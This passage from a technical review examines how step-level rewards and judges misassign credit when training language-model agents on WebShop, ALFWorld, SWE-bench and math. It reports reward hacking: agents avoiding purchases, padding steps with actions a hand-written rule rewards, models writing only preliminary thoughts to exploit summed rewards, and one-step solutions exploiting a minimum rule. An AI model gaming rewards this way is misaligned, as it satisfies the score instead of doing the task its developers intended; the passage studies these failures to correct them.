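If training compares every step with this overall average, a WebShop agent learns to search more and buy less. In a short trial, purchases in 128 attempts fell from 39 to 23 within three rounds. Final results could do little to correct this, because nearly all attempts failed at first and an agent that stops buying cannot succeed. The same comparison is useful in ALFWorld because the steps that complete a task score above average.

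For WebShop, Fan, Zheng and colleagues instead compare each step with others of its kind. They compare a purchase only with other purchases for the same task, so a good purchase gains credit, a bad one loses it, and the average credit for purchases is zero. With this change, purchases did not fall in the trial. They count a click that does nothing as the most common kind of step on its page, because if useless clicks were compared only with one another, their average credit would also be zero.

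With this correction, the agent has to learn from final results when to stop searching and buy. If the attempts at a task include only one purchase, the correction gives that purchase no credit. Someone also has to define the kinds of step, but the table shows that a developer can tell before training whether the correction is necessary.

Training can discourage a whole kind of action even without step scores. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies models that run code while solving math problems and receive a reward only for the final answer. Suppose two of four attempts succeed and each attempt has four turns. Each word has an advantage of +1 in a successful attempt and −1 in a failed one. If tool calls take up 20 words per turn in the successful attempts and 30 in the failed ones, their total credit is 160 − 240 = −80. Training then discourages tool calls overall, even though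 half the attempts succeeded.

This imbalance is common because models tend to retry after a tool call fails. If the final answer is wrong, the retry gets negative credit even if it worked. The proposed correction raises the advantage of all tool-call words for a problem by the same amount until their average is no longer negative. In the example, the average is −80/400 = −0.2, so the correction changes +1 and −1 to +1.2 and −0.8. Removing the correction from the full method lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six math benchmarks from 33.2% to 30.3%.

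Accurate step scores could help here by distinguishing a successful retry from a repeated failure. But *When Credit Turns Against Tools* does not test them, and the WebShop trial shows that they can introduce a similar bias.

A hand-written rule can also reward actions that don't help with the task. As a control in ALFWorld, Fan, Zheng and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that scores a step 0 if it is invalid, has no effect or exactly repeats an earlier step and its result, and 1 otherwise. The agent soon stopped making moves with no effect, but it looked around, checked its inventory and examined objects more often, all of which satisfy the rule. With the judge, these actions fell from 23% of steps to 3%.

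After 60 rounds, the agent trained with the rule solved 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% with the judge. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large. However, the rule was a weak baseline because it didn't include the advice about ALFWorld that the judge's question contained. A rule that rewarded only first visits and handling the right objects might have done much better.

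### Scores that rise with length

Some judges give higher scores as an attempt goes on, whether or not it is going well. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict from an unfinished attempt whether a programming agent will succeed. The model writes a checklist for the task, with items such as whether the agent has found the cause of the bug and whether it has tested its fix. The prediction is a weighted average of the scores on these items.

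They tested whether these predictions could serve as step scores by taking one attempt at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and scoring it every ten steps. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the final results were the same throughout. Cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, rose from 0.755 to 3.514, whereas always predicting 0.5 would give 0.693.

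Accurate predictions would individually rise or fall as the agent did well or badly, but their average over many attempts would stay at the agent's overall success rate, about 59%. A checklist score is likely to drift upwards because a longer attempt has had more time to satisfy the items, even if the patch is wrong.

If training rewarded changes in this score, an average attempt would earn 0.42 between steps 10 and 100 just for continuing. Potential-based shaping does not automatically prevent this. Removing the kettle in the earlier example restores the earlier potential, but a judge that reads the whole history may score the agent higher after each loop. One safeguard is to replace the last score with the actual result, so that the changes add up to the result minus the first score and a longer attempt earns nothing extra. This works only if training adds up the later rewards, which DM-PRM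 does not do.

Yao, Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing attempts at the same step or correcting the scores separately for each step. If every score at step 40 is too high by the same amount, the error then cancels out. RLAnything, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, also removes this kind of error because it compares steps with the same number.

Comparisons at a fixed step can work well in training. Yao, Zeng and colleagues stopped each attempt after 40 steps and trained a 9-billion-parameter agent on the judge's scores. It solved 51.6% of held-out tasks, compared with 49.7% for an agent trained on complete attempts and test results, and training used about half as many tokens. The judge agreed with the test results on only 60.9% of the pairs of attempts with different results. It also still depended on test results, because the researchers had used past ones to write the checklists for this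 experiment. The judge gave each unfinished attempt one score, without assigning credit to individual steps.

### Adding up scores or taking the lowest

In math, adding unnecessary steps can raise the total reward even when the scores do not drift. If each correct line earns a positive reward and training sums the rewards, ten correct but pointless lines worth 0.9 each add 9 to the total. The table shows a nine-step response from Cheng, Qiao and colleagues' training. Steps 1 to 3 are preliminary thoughts, and steps 4 to 9 are the solution. The sum column gives each step its own reward plus all later rewards. The last column uses only the lowest reward.

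| Step | PRM's reward | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The sum strongly rewards the preliminary thoughts and penalises every attempt to solve the problem. The model learned to write only the thoughts and leave out the solution. To prevent this, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues define the credit for step *t* as

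$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

where *w* is the step with the lowest reward. More good steps can no longer raise the total. In practice they use a smoother version that gives low rewards more weight, and in this example it penalises step 5, the first error, the most.

Training on the sum of step scores collapsed almost immediately, while training on the minimum matched training on checked answers in only 30% as many training steps. The models still sometimes exploited the minimum by producing solutions with one step or none, and fixing the one-step case required changing the baseline that training subtracts from the credit.

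Cheng, Qiao and colleagues tested the minimum only on math, where it makes sense because one uncorrected error can invalidate the whole solution. It also makes sense for an agent's irreversible mistakes. If an agent emails a customer's details to the wrong person, good work afterwards should not make up for it.

But an agent can often recover from a mistake, and training on the minimum step score doesn't reward it for doing so. Suppose an agent opens the wrong page, which scores −0.4, then goes back and finishes the task with steps that all score +0.8. The steps up to and including the mistake get −0.4, and the recovery steps get 0. The agent would have received the same credit if it had given up on the wrong page. A reward for changes in progress would restore the credit lost to the mistake, and a reward for the final result would also favour recovery.

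Scoring an attempt by its lowest step score can also discourage exploration. If the PRM scores one step in ten as bad, a five-step attempt has a 41% chance of containing at least one bad step, while a twenty-step attempt has an 88% chance. An agent could therefore improve its score by stopping early. A more sensible minimum for agents would exclude mistakes that no longer affect the task, much as AgentProcessBench's labels stop penalising an error once the agent corrects it. The PRM would then have to detect when a mistake no longer matters.
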